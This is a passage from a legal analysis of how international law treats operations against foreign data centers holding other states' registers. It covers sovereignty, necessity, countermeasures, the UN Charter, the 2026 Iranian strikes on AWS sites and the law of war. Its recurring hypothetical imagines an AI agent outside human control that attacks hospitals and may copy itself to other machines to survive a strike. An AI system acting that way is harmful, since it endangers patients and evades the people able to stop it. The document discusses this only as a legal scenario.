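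Britain and the United States want to keep more freedom to operate in foreign networks. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has become a separate rule that cyber operations can break, and the United States has avoided committing itself on the question. Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention, which requires coercion. On the British view, G may have no claim against A for a remote operation, because A is not trying to force G to do anything.

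The effects test doesn't settle whose sovereignty is violated when a government's data is held abroad. For example, A's operation might stop G's passport offices from working by disabling machines in H. Austria is the first state to have addressed this, according to Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. Austria's view is that destroying data in a data embassy may violate both states' sovereignty, which would give G its own claim.

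Under Austria's wider position paper, an operation that "temporarily prevents access to essential governmental services" may also violate sovereignty (quoted in *National position of Austria (2024)*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn). Together, the two passages would give G a reasonable claim if a live service went down for two days. However, both use the word "may", and the second does not mention servers abroad.

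The Czech Republic goes into more detail about government services. According to CCDCOE, it counts an operation as a violation if it significantly disrupts essential government functions, such as when ransomware delays pension payments. But the Czech list covers operations "in a State's territory", so G would argue that the unpaid pensioners are in G's territory, while A would argue that the operation took place in H.

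Another government, apparently Israel's, asked whether protecting the data that governments increasingly store on foreign companies' servers abroad would not be "a sovereign interest in this case as well". In its statement, published in the Cyber Policy Portal, it left the question open and said there are no easy answers.

G's position seems the better one under the effects test. The law protects governmental functions separately from territory because a state can suffer serious interference without physical damage at home, and the server's location makes little difference to a citizen who cannot get a passport. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a worked example for lawyers, supports this reading by analogy. It treats ransomware that blocked a country's electronic court filing as interference with a governmental function, although the courts still existed and their buildings were undamaged. But those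 systems were part of the victim state's own infrastructure, so the example does not settle whether the same applies to servers abroad.

Even then, the claim depends on what A interrupts. If G keeps only a backup in H, a two-day outage stops no government function, and A may owe G nothing under this test. A short outage would have a similar result if G's only copy were in H but G was not using it. Destroying that copy, however, would leave G unable to prove who its citizens are. Austria's statement covers this kind of loss, but Austria wrote about data embassies and did not say whether a ministry's account in a public cloud counts as one.

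Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict French and African view, because states that want legal protection for their own AI models have a growing interest in it. This shift would strengthen H more than G unless other governments also follow Austria. Customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding, so one government's position paper can only begin to change it.

A can avoid much of this by being precise. If it could stop the AI agent and leave every other system in the building running, G would have no loss to complain of, whichever camp is right about H. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue that some cyber sabotage of another country's AI development would break no rule of international law. They mean operations that fall short of force and do not coerce the other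 state. They write about American operations against Chinese data and don't discuss a bystander's registers.

### Excuses and G's consent

Even if A breaches a duty to G, it can plead one of the six excuses listed in the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of legal experts, adopted the articles in 2001 and published them with a commentary. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as statements of customary law.

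Two of the six are of little use to A. *Force majeure* excuses what a state could not avoid doing, but A would be acting by choice. Distress covers an official who breaks a rule to save people in his or her care, typically by taking a ship into a foreign port during a storm.

Consent could be very useful, because A can seek it from G as well as H. If G has only a backup in the building and a good copy elsewhere, it might agree to lose the use of the site for a few days. That would remove G's complaint but not H's. However, G would have to reveal what it keeps in the building, and a state at war may not trust A with that information. A may also fear that the AI system can read G's email. Still, if the operation must happen within hours, a telephone call to G's capital is an easy precaution.

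### Countermeasures against H

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. So A must show that H itself has broken international law. The private firm's AI system attacked the hospitals, so H's breach would have to be its failure to stop the attack.

Austria accepts that if a state knows, or should know, that someone is using computers on its territory to violate other states' rights, it must take reasonable measures to end this. Austria's example is a government that refuses to investigate a ransomware gang after the victim state has traced the attack to its territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues from human rights law that a state must address threats to life that arise on its territory and endanger people abroad, and that such threats could include an AI system that humans no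 longer control.

The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a host that tries and fails has not necessarily broken it. A has a good case for countermeasures if H can cut the power and will not, but a weak one if H sends technicians who cannot get in. Some states also doubt that the duty is legally binding in cyberspace. A acts at its own risk, because a mistaken belief that H has done wrong is no defence.

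The Corfu Channel case shows that both states can be in the wrong. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the British navy later swept the channel without Albania's consent. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions, because Albania must have known about the mines, but also held that the minesweeping violated Albanian sovereignty.

This excuse is narrower when G's data is involved, because G has done nothing wrong. Under Article 49, an injured state may take countermeasures only "against a State which is responsible for an internationally wrongful act". If A's operation also breaches a duty to G, H's misconduct doesn't excuse that breach.

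Countermeasures may, however, harm other states incidentally, according to the commentary reproduced with later decisions in ILSA's *Countermeasures*. If A suspended H's right to send goods across A's territory, traders in other countries might lose money, but their governments could not complain unless they had rights of their own in the matter.

An arbitral tribunal applied this distinction in 2008. Mexico had imposed a tax that harmed an American company, Corn Products International, and defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal held that a countermeasure may affect a third party's interests but not its rights. It found that the North American trade agreement gave investors rights of their own, so Mexico could not use this defence against the company.

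G's position therefore depends on the dispute about sovereignty. If disrupting G's registers violates its sovereignty, A has infringed G's right and cannot justify doing so as a countermeasure against H. On the British view, G has lost something valuable but A has infringed none of its rights, so the harm is incidental.

Another problem with Mexico's defence was that the tribunal could not decide whether the United States had broken the trade agreement, because the United States was not a party to the case. If G sued A and H was not a party, A might also be unable to prove that H had done wrong, and its defence would then fail for that reason alone.

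Article 49 also requires A to choose reversible measures as far as possible, so that A and H can return to normal relations. This helps G too, since cutting a network link for two days is easy to undo, but wiping disks that hold the only copy of some data is not. In an older arbitration over a Portuguese ship that Germany sank in the First World War, the tribunal accepted that lawful reprisals may affect innocent people, but it expected the injured state to avoid or limit such effects where it could.

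### Whether a register counts as a diplomatic archive

Article 50 lists duties that a state must meet even when it takes countermeasures. It may not use force as a countermeasure, which rules out a strike on the building. It must also respect "the inviolability of diplomatic or consular agents, premises, archives and documents". G could argue that a data embassy's contents are such archives, since its agreement with H uses the same legal terms.

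The argument will probably fail for an ordinary register, because Article 50 preserves duties that A already has, and A has no duty under an agreement between G and H. The Estonian treaty also calls the data "archives of the Republic of Estonia", not archives of an embassy, and Luxembourg's explanatory memorandum says the site is not an embassy.

The exception's purpose supports the same conclusion. According to the commentary that ILSA reproduces, the exception keeps diplomatic channels open between the two states in dispute. If a government could seize diplomats or their papers whenever it felt wronged, diplomats would become "resident hostages". G's land register plays no part in talks between A and H.

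Austria's position helps G a little, because it lists data embassies with diplomatic missions among the sites whose computers are inviolable. But Austria bases that inviolability on "treaty or customary international law as applicable", and says in the same passage that the agreements bind only their parties. It does not identify a customary rule that would make G's registers inviolable against A.

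Some data in the building could still qualify. G's embassy in H might keep its email there, or hold the only keys to a backup. Such data is much more like diplomatic archives, so A would face the unresolved question of whether third states must respect them. Careful planners in A would try to spare an embassy's files even if their lawyers thought the files were unprotected.

If A gets this wrong, G also becomes an injured state and may take countermeasures against A. G's allies might want to join in. Estonia, the best-known guest state, was the first government to argue that states may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally. France has rejected the idea, and most governments have not endorsed it.

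### Necessity and the harm to G

Necessity fits G's situation better because it does not require the injured state to have done anything wrong. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton 2016) describes it as a defence for breaching an obligation to "a less imperilled State". A could plead it against both H and G.

Under Article 25, A must show that its operation was the "only way" to protect one of its essential interests from a serious and imminent danger. The operation also must not seriously impair an essential interest of a state to which A owes the duty, or of the international community as a whole. A cannot rely on the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger, for instance if the agent had escaped from a laboratory run by A's government.

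The safety of hospital patients is an essential interest. Attacks already under way would also meet the imminence requirement more easily than a forecast that the AI system might become dangerous. A needs evidence of the danger, and its own opinion is not enough. The International Court of Justice made this clear in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea that environmental dangers excused it for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube.

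"The only way" is a strict condition: the plea fails if there is a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and that includes cooperation with other states. A would have to show why it could not get help from H, the cloud company or G in time. If A is the cloud company's home country, it may be able to order the company to suspend the AI operator's account, which would harm nobody else.

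The commentary also excludes anything beyond what is strictly needed. If A could stop the agent by disabling one hall, necessity would not cover shutting down the whole building. G's presence makes it more important for A to prove that the narrower operation would have failed, because G is the state most likely to dispute this.

Britain's bombing of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* is a useful comparison. The Liberian ship ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and its oil threatened the coast. After other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain gave no legal justification, but the International Law Commission cites the case in its discussion of necessity. A could argue that it, too, destroyed someone else's property to stop a spreading danger. But the wreck was outside any state's territory, and no government lost its records when the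 wreck was destroyed.

The harm the operation would do to G depends on what G keeps in the building. If it is a backup and another good copy exists elsewhere, A's case is easy, because losing the backup would rarely seriously impair an essential interest.

The case is harder when G is running a live service. A's plea would probably succeed if people were dying in A's hospitals and G could do most of the work on paper during a two-day outage. The plea would be much weaker if A's operation corrupted the software and G's services stayed offline for three months. The legal result could therefore depend on how quickly G can switch to its other copy, which A is unlikely to know.

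If the building holds G's only copy, a reversible outage may do no serious harm because G is not using the data. Destroying the copy would almost certainly defeat the plea, because a state that can't prove who its citizens are or who owns its land has lost something essential that money cannot replace.

A might answer that thousands of its citizens would otherwise have died. The text of Article 25 does not obviously allow that answer, since it rules out the excuse whenever the act seriously impairs an essential interest of the other state. The commentary is more flexible and treats the condition as a comparison, in which A's interest must outweigh all the others on a reasonable assessment. An AI system that threatened many countries would be the hardest case, because A could then say it was also protecting the international community. A tribunal might accept the loss of one state's registers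 to prevent something far worse, but it would have to follow the commentary rather than the stricter text of the article.

Article 25 protects the interests of states "towards which the obligation exists". If the British view is right, A owes G no duty and its only breach is towards H. A would then need no excuse against G, and on a literal reading G's losses would not count when A pleaded necessity against H. H could still argue that they count, because the commentary refers to all competing interests. Otherwise A could defend itself against H by pointing to H's small loss, even if G's was much larger.

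A probably could not rely on its ignorance to support the plea. The commentary allows some uncertainty about the danger itself, provided A relied on the evidence reasonably available at the time. It makes no similar allowance for harm to other states, and the test in Article 25 is whether the act seriously impaired G's interest, not whether A knew that it would. If A destroys a building without finding out what it contains, A probably bears the legal risk that G's last copy was inside.

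A's duty to G continues even when necessity excuses a breach of it. Once the danger ends, A must stop interfering, so it could not keep control of the site's network to watch for further activity. Article 27 also leaves open a claim for compensation. According to the commentary, a state could otherwise shift the burden of protecting itself onto "an innocent third State". Hungary accepted before the Court in 1997 that it would have to compensate its partner even if necessity excused its conduct.

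However, the article refers only to "material loss" and does not specify when a state must pay. The cost of new servers should qualify, but it is much less certain that the losses of citizens who could not sell a house for a month would.

### Strikes and the UN Charter

Bombing the data center would be a use of force, which the UN Charter bans. Some remote operations may also count as force. Austria gives the example of a cyber operation that severely damages a power station and causes a blackout lasting several hours. If A attacked H's electricity supply to shut down one data center, it could therefore turn a limited operation into a much more serious breach.

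Necessity does not justify breaking this ban on force. According to the commentary, whether necessity can excuse force depends on the rules on force themselves. Corn and Jensen list three exceptions to the ban: the host's consent (which H has not given here), authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

A could claim self-defence only if the AI system's attacks were grave enough, for instance because they killed or injured many people. It is also unclear whether an AI system that nobody controls can commit an "armed attack". Even if it can, A would be striking a country that did not launch the attack. Austria accepts self-defence against private attackers abroad only if the host supports them or has completely lost authority over the territory. H still has a working government, so its hesitation would not meet that test. The United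 States and some other governments also accept self-defence when the host is unwilling or unable to stop the attack.

A keeps its right of self-defence even if the data center holds G's data, but that right may not answer G's complaint. Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses lawful self-defence against the attacker, but its commentary expressly leaves open the effects on third states such as G. A would also have to show that the strike was necessary and proportionate, and destroying another country's population register should count against the strike. If the strike begins an armed conflict, the law of war limits what A may hit.

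A Security Council decision would give A the strongest legal basis. The Council can order H to shut down the data center, or authorise A to do it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter prevail over their duties under any other international agreement. If the Council ordered the shutdown, H would have to obey even though it had promised G that the room would be inviolable. G could hardly call this a breach, because it accepted the same rule when it joined the United Nations.

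Article 103 refers to obligations, whereas an authorisation would only permit A to act. But Britain's House of Lords held in 2007, in a case about a man detained by British forces in Iraq, that the article covers authorisations too. The article mentions conflicts only with other agreements, so lawyers can argue about whether it also overrides customary rules such as sovereignty. Governments usually behave as though it does.

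The Council could protect G in the same resolution, for example by requiring A to try a network cut first or to give G six hours to copy its registers. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and one of them, the United States, is home to the largest cloud companies. A can't count on getting a resolution while its hospitals are under attack.

The table assumes that A owes G a duty. If A owes G no duty, G's data matters only as a factor in A's dispute with H.

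| Excuse | Effect of G's data | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| G's consent | G can give up its own complaint | Excuses A towards G, but not towards H |
| Countermeasure against H | G has done no wrong, so the excuse does not cover a breach of G's rights | May excuse a remote operation towards H; no excuse towards G, and none for a strike |
| Necessity | The plea fails if A seriously impairs an essential interest of G | Likely to succeed for a backup if the other conditions are met; uncertain for a live service; almost certain to fail if A destroys an only copy; no excuse for the use of force |
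| Self-defence | The effect on third states is unsettled; harm to G counts against proportionality | May justify a strike against H after an armed attack, but G may still have a claim |
| Security Council decision | Charter duties override G's treaty protection | Strongest basis, within any limits the Council sets to protect the registers |

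## The 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers and the law of war on shared sites

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against neighbouring Gulf states. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers of this kind.

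### What the strikes destroyed

AWS first reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes disabled two of the three availability zones in AWS's UAE region and one zone in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Three large banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. Some of the affected companies did little business in the Middle East and had not known their systems depended on data centers there.

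More attacks followed, and AWS reported another disruption in Bahrain on 24 March. An Iranian strike damaged its operations there again in early April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). The Guards also threatened Stargate UAE, a large AI data center planned in Abu Dhabi. On 21 July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim, and AWS's Bahrain region had already been offline for months.

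At the end of April, AWS warned that repairs would take several months and suspended billing. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

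A customer that kept copies of its data in several zones in Bahrain could still have lost all of them. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS has not published how much data was lost or how many customers lost it.

### Whose records were there

Bahrain's government was probably among the affected customers. Its portal for online procedures was inaccessible during the disruption on 24 March, according to Channels TV's *Amazon’s Cloud Arm Says Bahrain Service Disrupted After Drone Attacks* (2026). Bahrain's digital government authority, iGA, says 72 government bodies have moved more than 85 percent of their processes and systems to the cloud. It has not published how many of these systems were in the damaged buildings or whether the government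 permanently lost any records.

None of the main accounts names a foreign government that kept registers at these sites. There may have been one, since Bahrain's 2018 law covers foreign governments' data.

### When a data center is a military objective

The law of war applies once states are fighting each other, regardless of who started it. It allows attacks only on military objectives, and everything else is a civilian object. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this rule to the strikes in the most detail.

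A data center counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. This definition comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but the definition binds them as customary law.

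A data center that runs an army's targeting software clearly contributes to military action, while one that only stores personnel files for park rangers does not. The army must be using that particular building or planning to, so a contract with the cloud company isn't enough, and neither is having once trained an AI model there. American ownership doesn't make a site a military objective either, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out.

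An attack can meet the second condition even if the army has copies of its data elsewhere, because destroying one data center still offers some military advantage, according to Just Security. But that advantage is small, and the attacker has to weigh it against civilian harm.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (quoted in Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). This is a poor legal justification, because an attacker has to establish that a building is a military objective before striking it and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt.

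Iranian state media also argued that the US military uses AI systems on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude. The military does use AWS, but no public evidence shows it used these data centers. US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military premises. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites were used for military work. It suggests Iran may have wanted to scare off investors and disrupt daily life.

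Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security gives no final verdict because too few facts are public, but considers them unlawful if no army was using the sites or was almost certain to use them. The public evidence points towards a violation, since the reason Fars gave suggests that Iran did not know what the centers did.

A guest state's land register would normally fail the first condition, since it does not help anyone fight. A population register is less clearly civilian if the guest state is at war and its army uses the register to find conscripts. The greater risk comes from other customers in the same building. RUSI notes that Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on the public cloud. If Delta shared a building with Ukraine's land register, Russia could argue that the building was a military objective.

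### Two views of a shared building

The prevailing view is that a whole building becomes a military objective once an army uses part of it for operations. The attacker must still follow the rules of proportionality and precautions. Under the proportionality rule, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The precautions rule requires the attacker to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce that harm. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the building's civilian parts counts as civilian harm under these rules.

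The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian parts of a shared site, at least when it can't hit one part without damaging the rest. On this view, an attacker may destroy a data center that runs military AI without weighing the loss of the civilian servers inside, but it must still weigh harm to people in the building and to other buildings nearby.

The ICRC is the best-known supporter of the other view, under which the attacker would have to weigh damage to the civilian parts of the site, such as servers with no military use. The attacker would also have to choose a narrower method if one is feasible, such as disabling the military servers remotely or hitting only the hall where they stand.

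The ICRC's view gives a guest state useful protection if the state has its own hall and the attacker knows this. It helps less in a public cloud, where the army and the guest state may share a physical server. The attacker could argue that there was no separate civilian part to spare. But a remote operation might still stop the army's software without damaging the disks. Moffet and Travers cite the Tallinn Manual for the position that a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center is indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more focused cyber weapon against the military servers.

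On both views, the attacker must also consider foreseeable harm outside the building. If patients are likely to die because a hospital loses a register it needs to identify them, those deaths count, but inconvenience such as a week without passports does not. The law is unsettled on whether a system's loss of function counts if nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged.

The proportionality rule doesn't specify the nationality of civilians, so deaths in the guest state should count as much as deaths in the host state. But deaths in the guest state are harder to foresee, because an attacker that doesn't know whose register is in the building can't easily predict which hospitals will need it.

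### Whether the register itself is an "object"

The law of war protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. The Tallinn Manual's majority view is that it is not, because data is intangible. Israel has said that only tangible things can be objects. But France considers that the rule against attacking civilian objects protects civilian data such as bank and medical records.

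The ICRC makes a strong argument that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their legal protection. If Estonia kept its land register in ledgers, burning them would clearly destroy a civilian object. It would be odd if the law allowed an enemy to delete the same entries just because they are on a disk.

Supporters of the narrower position can answer that armies routinely delete, block and alter data without hurting anyone. If the law treated all data as an object, a cyber operation that erased a trivial civilian file might count as an unlawful attack. One possible compromise, which a minority of the Tallinn experts favoured, is to protect only data essential to civilians. Population and land registers would probably qualify.

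The dispute matters most for remote operations. If data is not an object, an army could delete a foreign register without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects, as long as the hardware kept working and no physical harm was foreseeable. Other rules, such as those on sovereignty, might still forbid it.

In a physical strike the disks are objects on either view, but whether the data is also an object changes what the attacker has to weigh. The table covers a case in which the building is a military objective and G's register is civilian.

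| | If data is not an object | If data is an object |
|---|---|---|
| The whole building is the target | Only harm to people or to property outside the target counts | Probably the same, though G could argue that its data is separate from the building |
| Civilian parts count | Damage to G's servers also counts | Damage to the servers and the loss of the register both count |

If data is not an object, the loss of G's only population register might count for no more than the price of the disks that held it. Any resulting harm would count only if it were physical and foreseeable.

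Treating data as an object can also work against a guest state. UNIDIR notes that military data could then be a lawful target in itself, and an attacker might destroy part of a data center to reach it. Other customers' registers could be lost in the same strike.

### A guest state that is neutral

Suppose A and H are at war, and G is neutral but keeps its registers in H. Neutrality protects G's own territory from attack, but it gives G's property in H little more protection than civilian property there already has. A is not allowed to target G's registers, but if they share a building with H's military systems, the disagreement about the civilian parts of shared sites applies to them too.

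A case from the Spanish-American War suggests that G may not get compensation. In 1898 the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to a British company, although Britain was neutral. An arbitral tribunal rejected the company's claim in 1923, ruling that states need not pay for property they damage through legitimate acts of war. Abuwasel concludes from this that private claims over the 2026 strikes are very unlikely to succeed.

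G would have a somewhat better case than the telegraph company, whose concession from Spain required it to carry Spanish government messages, because G's land register does nothing for H's army. The precedent also applies only to lawful acts of war. If A attacked a purely civilian data center, it would owe reparation, although making it pay could take years.

G might instead claim against the cloud company. In 2017, Dubai's highest court made a company bear the risk in a dispute about a cancelled charter flight. The ruling suggests that a company that signs contracts during a regional war can't easily call military disruption unforeseeable. Abuwasel expects courts in the region to use the same reasoning to make cloud companies give refunds. A refund would cover G's hosting fees but would not replace its registers.

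G's position is different if G is at war and H is neutral. If Russia bombed a data center in Luxembourg to destroy Ukrainian records, it would be attacking the territory of a neutral country that belongs to NATO. Fear of the consequences probably protects a foreign copy better than any clause in a hosting agreement. This protection is weaker if G also runs military systems there. UNIDIR warns that armies' use of foreign clouds may tempt their enemies to strike data centers in neutral states.

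### What embassy protection adds in wartime

The Vienna Convention still applies in wartime. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2005, when it held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had violated the Convention through attacks on Uganda's embassy in Kinshasa. Under Article 45, if two states break off diplomatic relations or one recalls its mission, the host must still protect the mission's premises, property and archives, "even in case of armed conflict". The sending state may also entrust them to a third state that the host accepts.

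Article 45 would help G most if G and H went to war. H could not seize the files of G's embassy just because the ambassador had left. If the embassy controlled a backup in a commercial data center, G could argue that Article 45 covered the backup too. That argument would not extend to an ordinary ministry register.

The article places this duty on "the receiving state", which is H, so it does not oblige A to spare G's embassy, let alone a server room that has been given an embassy's legal protection. G would rely mainly on the general rule that A must treat an embassy as a civilian building unless someone uses it for military action.

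Attackers sometimes hit embassies. In March 2026, drones struck the US embassies in Riyadh and Kuwait and the US consulate in Dubai, according to Human Rights Watch, which could not confirm whether there were military targets inside. In 1999, American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, in which China was neutral. The United States called the bombing a mistake and paid China $28 million for the damage. An embassy's status can therefore make an attack politically damaging for the attacker, even if it doesn't prevent the attack.

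A data embassy could benefit from this only if the attacker knew it was there. If H told A which hall held G's registers, A could no longer claim not to know about the civilian harm, and in the ICRC's view A would have to try to spare that hall.

### If the target is an AI system that no army uses

The law of war applies only in an armed conflict, so a dangerous AI system would not trigger it by itself. But A would probably start an armed conflict by bombing H's data center, just as Iran's bombardment started conflicts with the UAE and Bahrain. The data center would therefore have to qualify as a military objective.

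A data center running a dangerous AI agent might well not qualify as a military objective. Suppose a private firm's agent is breaking into A's hospitals and H's army is not involved. The agent isn't contributing to any army's operations, so the data center would remain a civilian object, and A could not lawfully bomb it. This would hold even if A had a right of self-defence under the UN Charter, because an attack must comply with both the Charter and the law of war.

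This gives G better protection than it would have next to a military system, because A would have no right to bomb the building.

A could reply that the definition refers to "military action" without specifying whose. If the agent was killing people on the scale of an armed attack, A might call the agent a hostile force and the data center its base. This would stretch rules written for human armies, and no court appears to have considered this argument. A's case would be much stronger if H's army was using the agent, or if H was deliberately letting it attack A.

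The law therefore favours a remote operation, at least if A can stop the agent without physical damage. Such an operation might not start an armed conflict or count as an "attack" under the law of war, but A would still need one of the peacetime excuses for acting without H's consent.

A could still use the rules on precautions as a checklist, even when they don't bind it. The rules require a planner to verify the target, look for a narrower method and consider civilian harm before acting. They also require a warning, if circumstances permit, before an attack that may affect civilians, but in an AI emergency the warning could also alert the agent.

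The Gulf strikes also suggest that A could bomb the data center and destroy G's records without stopping the AI system. The customers that recovered were mostly those that had copies elsewhere or could still reach their data. An agent that can copy itself to other machines may survive in the same way, while a register whose only copy was in the building is lost.

### What governments have done since

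There is little public evidence that governments have moved their registers because of the strikes. Bahrain's iGA renewed its agreement with AWS's approved partner for the government sector in October 2026, according to Gulf Daily News' *iGA signs strategic deal with Computer World* (2026). Bahrain has also been preparing national data centers for systems that it cannot move to an outside cloud, though it is unclear whether the war prompted this.

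The UAE has considered putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Underground sites could protect servers from drones better than ordinary buildings do, but the data would still be in the UAE. Ukraine is instead looking for a protected site abroad.

AWS advised its customers to move to other regions, but some may not have been allowed to. Many governments require certain public data to stay within their borders. Abuwasel points out that such rules can leave a backup in the same danger zone as the original, and that an emergency move abroad might violate the rules. Ukraine avoided this problem by changing its rules in the first weeks of its war.

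The strikes give a government that keeps its data at home a good reason to store a copy in another country. But Iran deliberately attacked American companies' sites, so a guest state that moves its data from a local data center to an American cloud abroad may protect it from one enemy while exposing it to attack by another.

Governments could also reduce the danger by keeping military systems out of data centers that hold civilian records. The law of war already requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilian objects under their control. Moffet and Travers argue that this means physically separating military data centers from civilian ones, while UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires strict separation. South Korea has a separate center for defence data. Israel argues that the big cloud companies offer computing power that its own data centers can't match.

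Many governments would first have to find out where their own systems are. According to RUSI, most states do not know in detail which cloud infrastructure their critical services depend on, or where it is.
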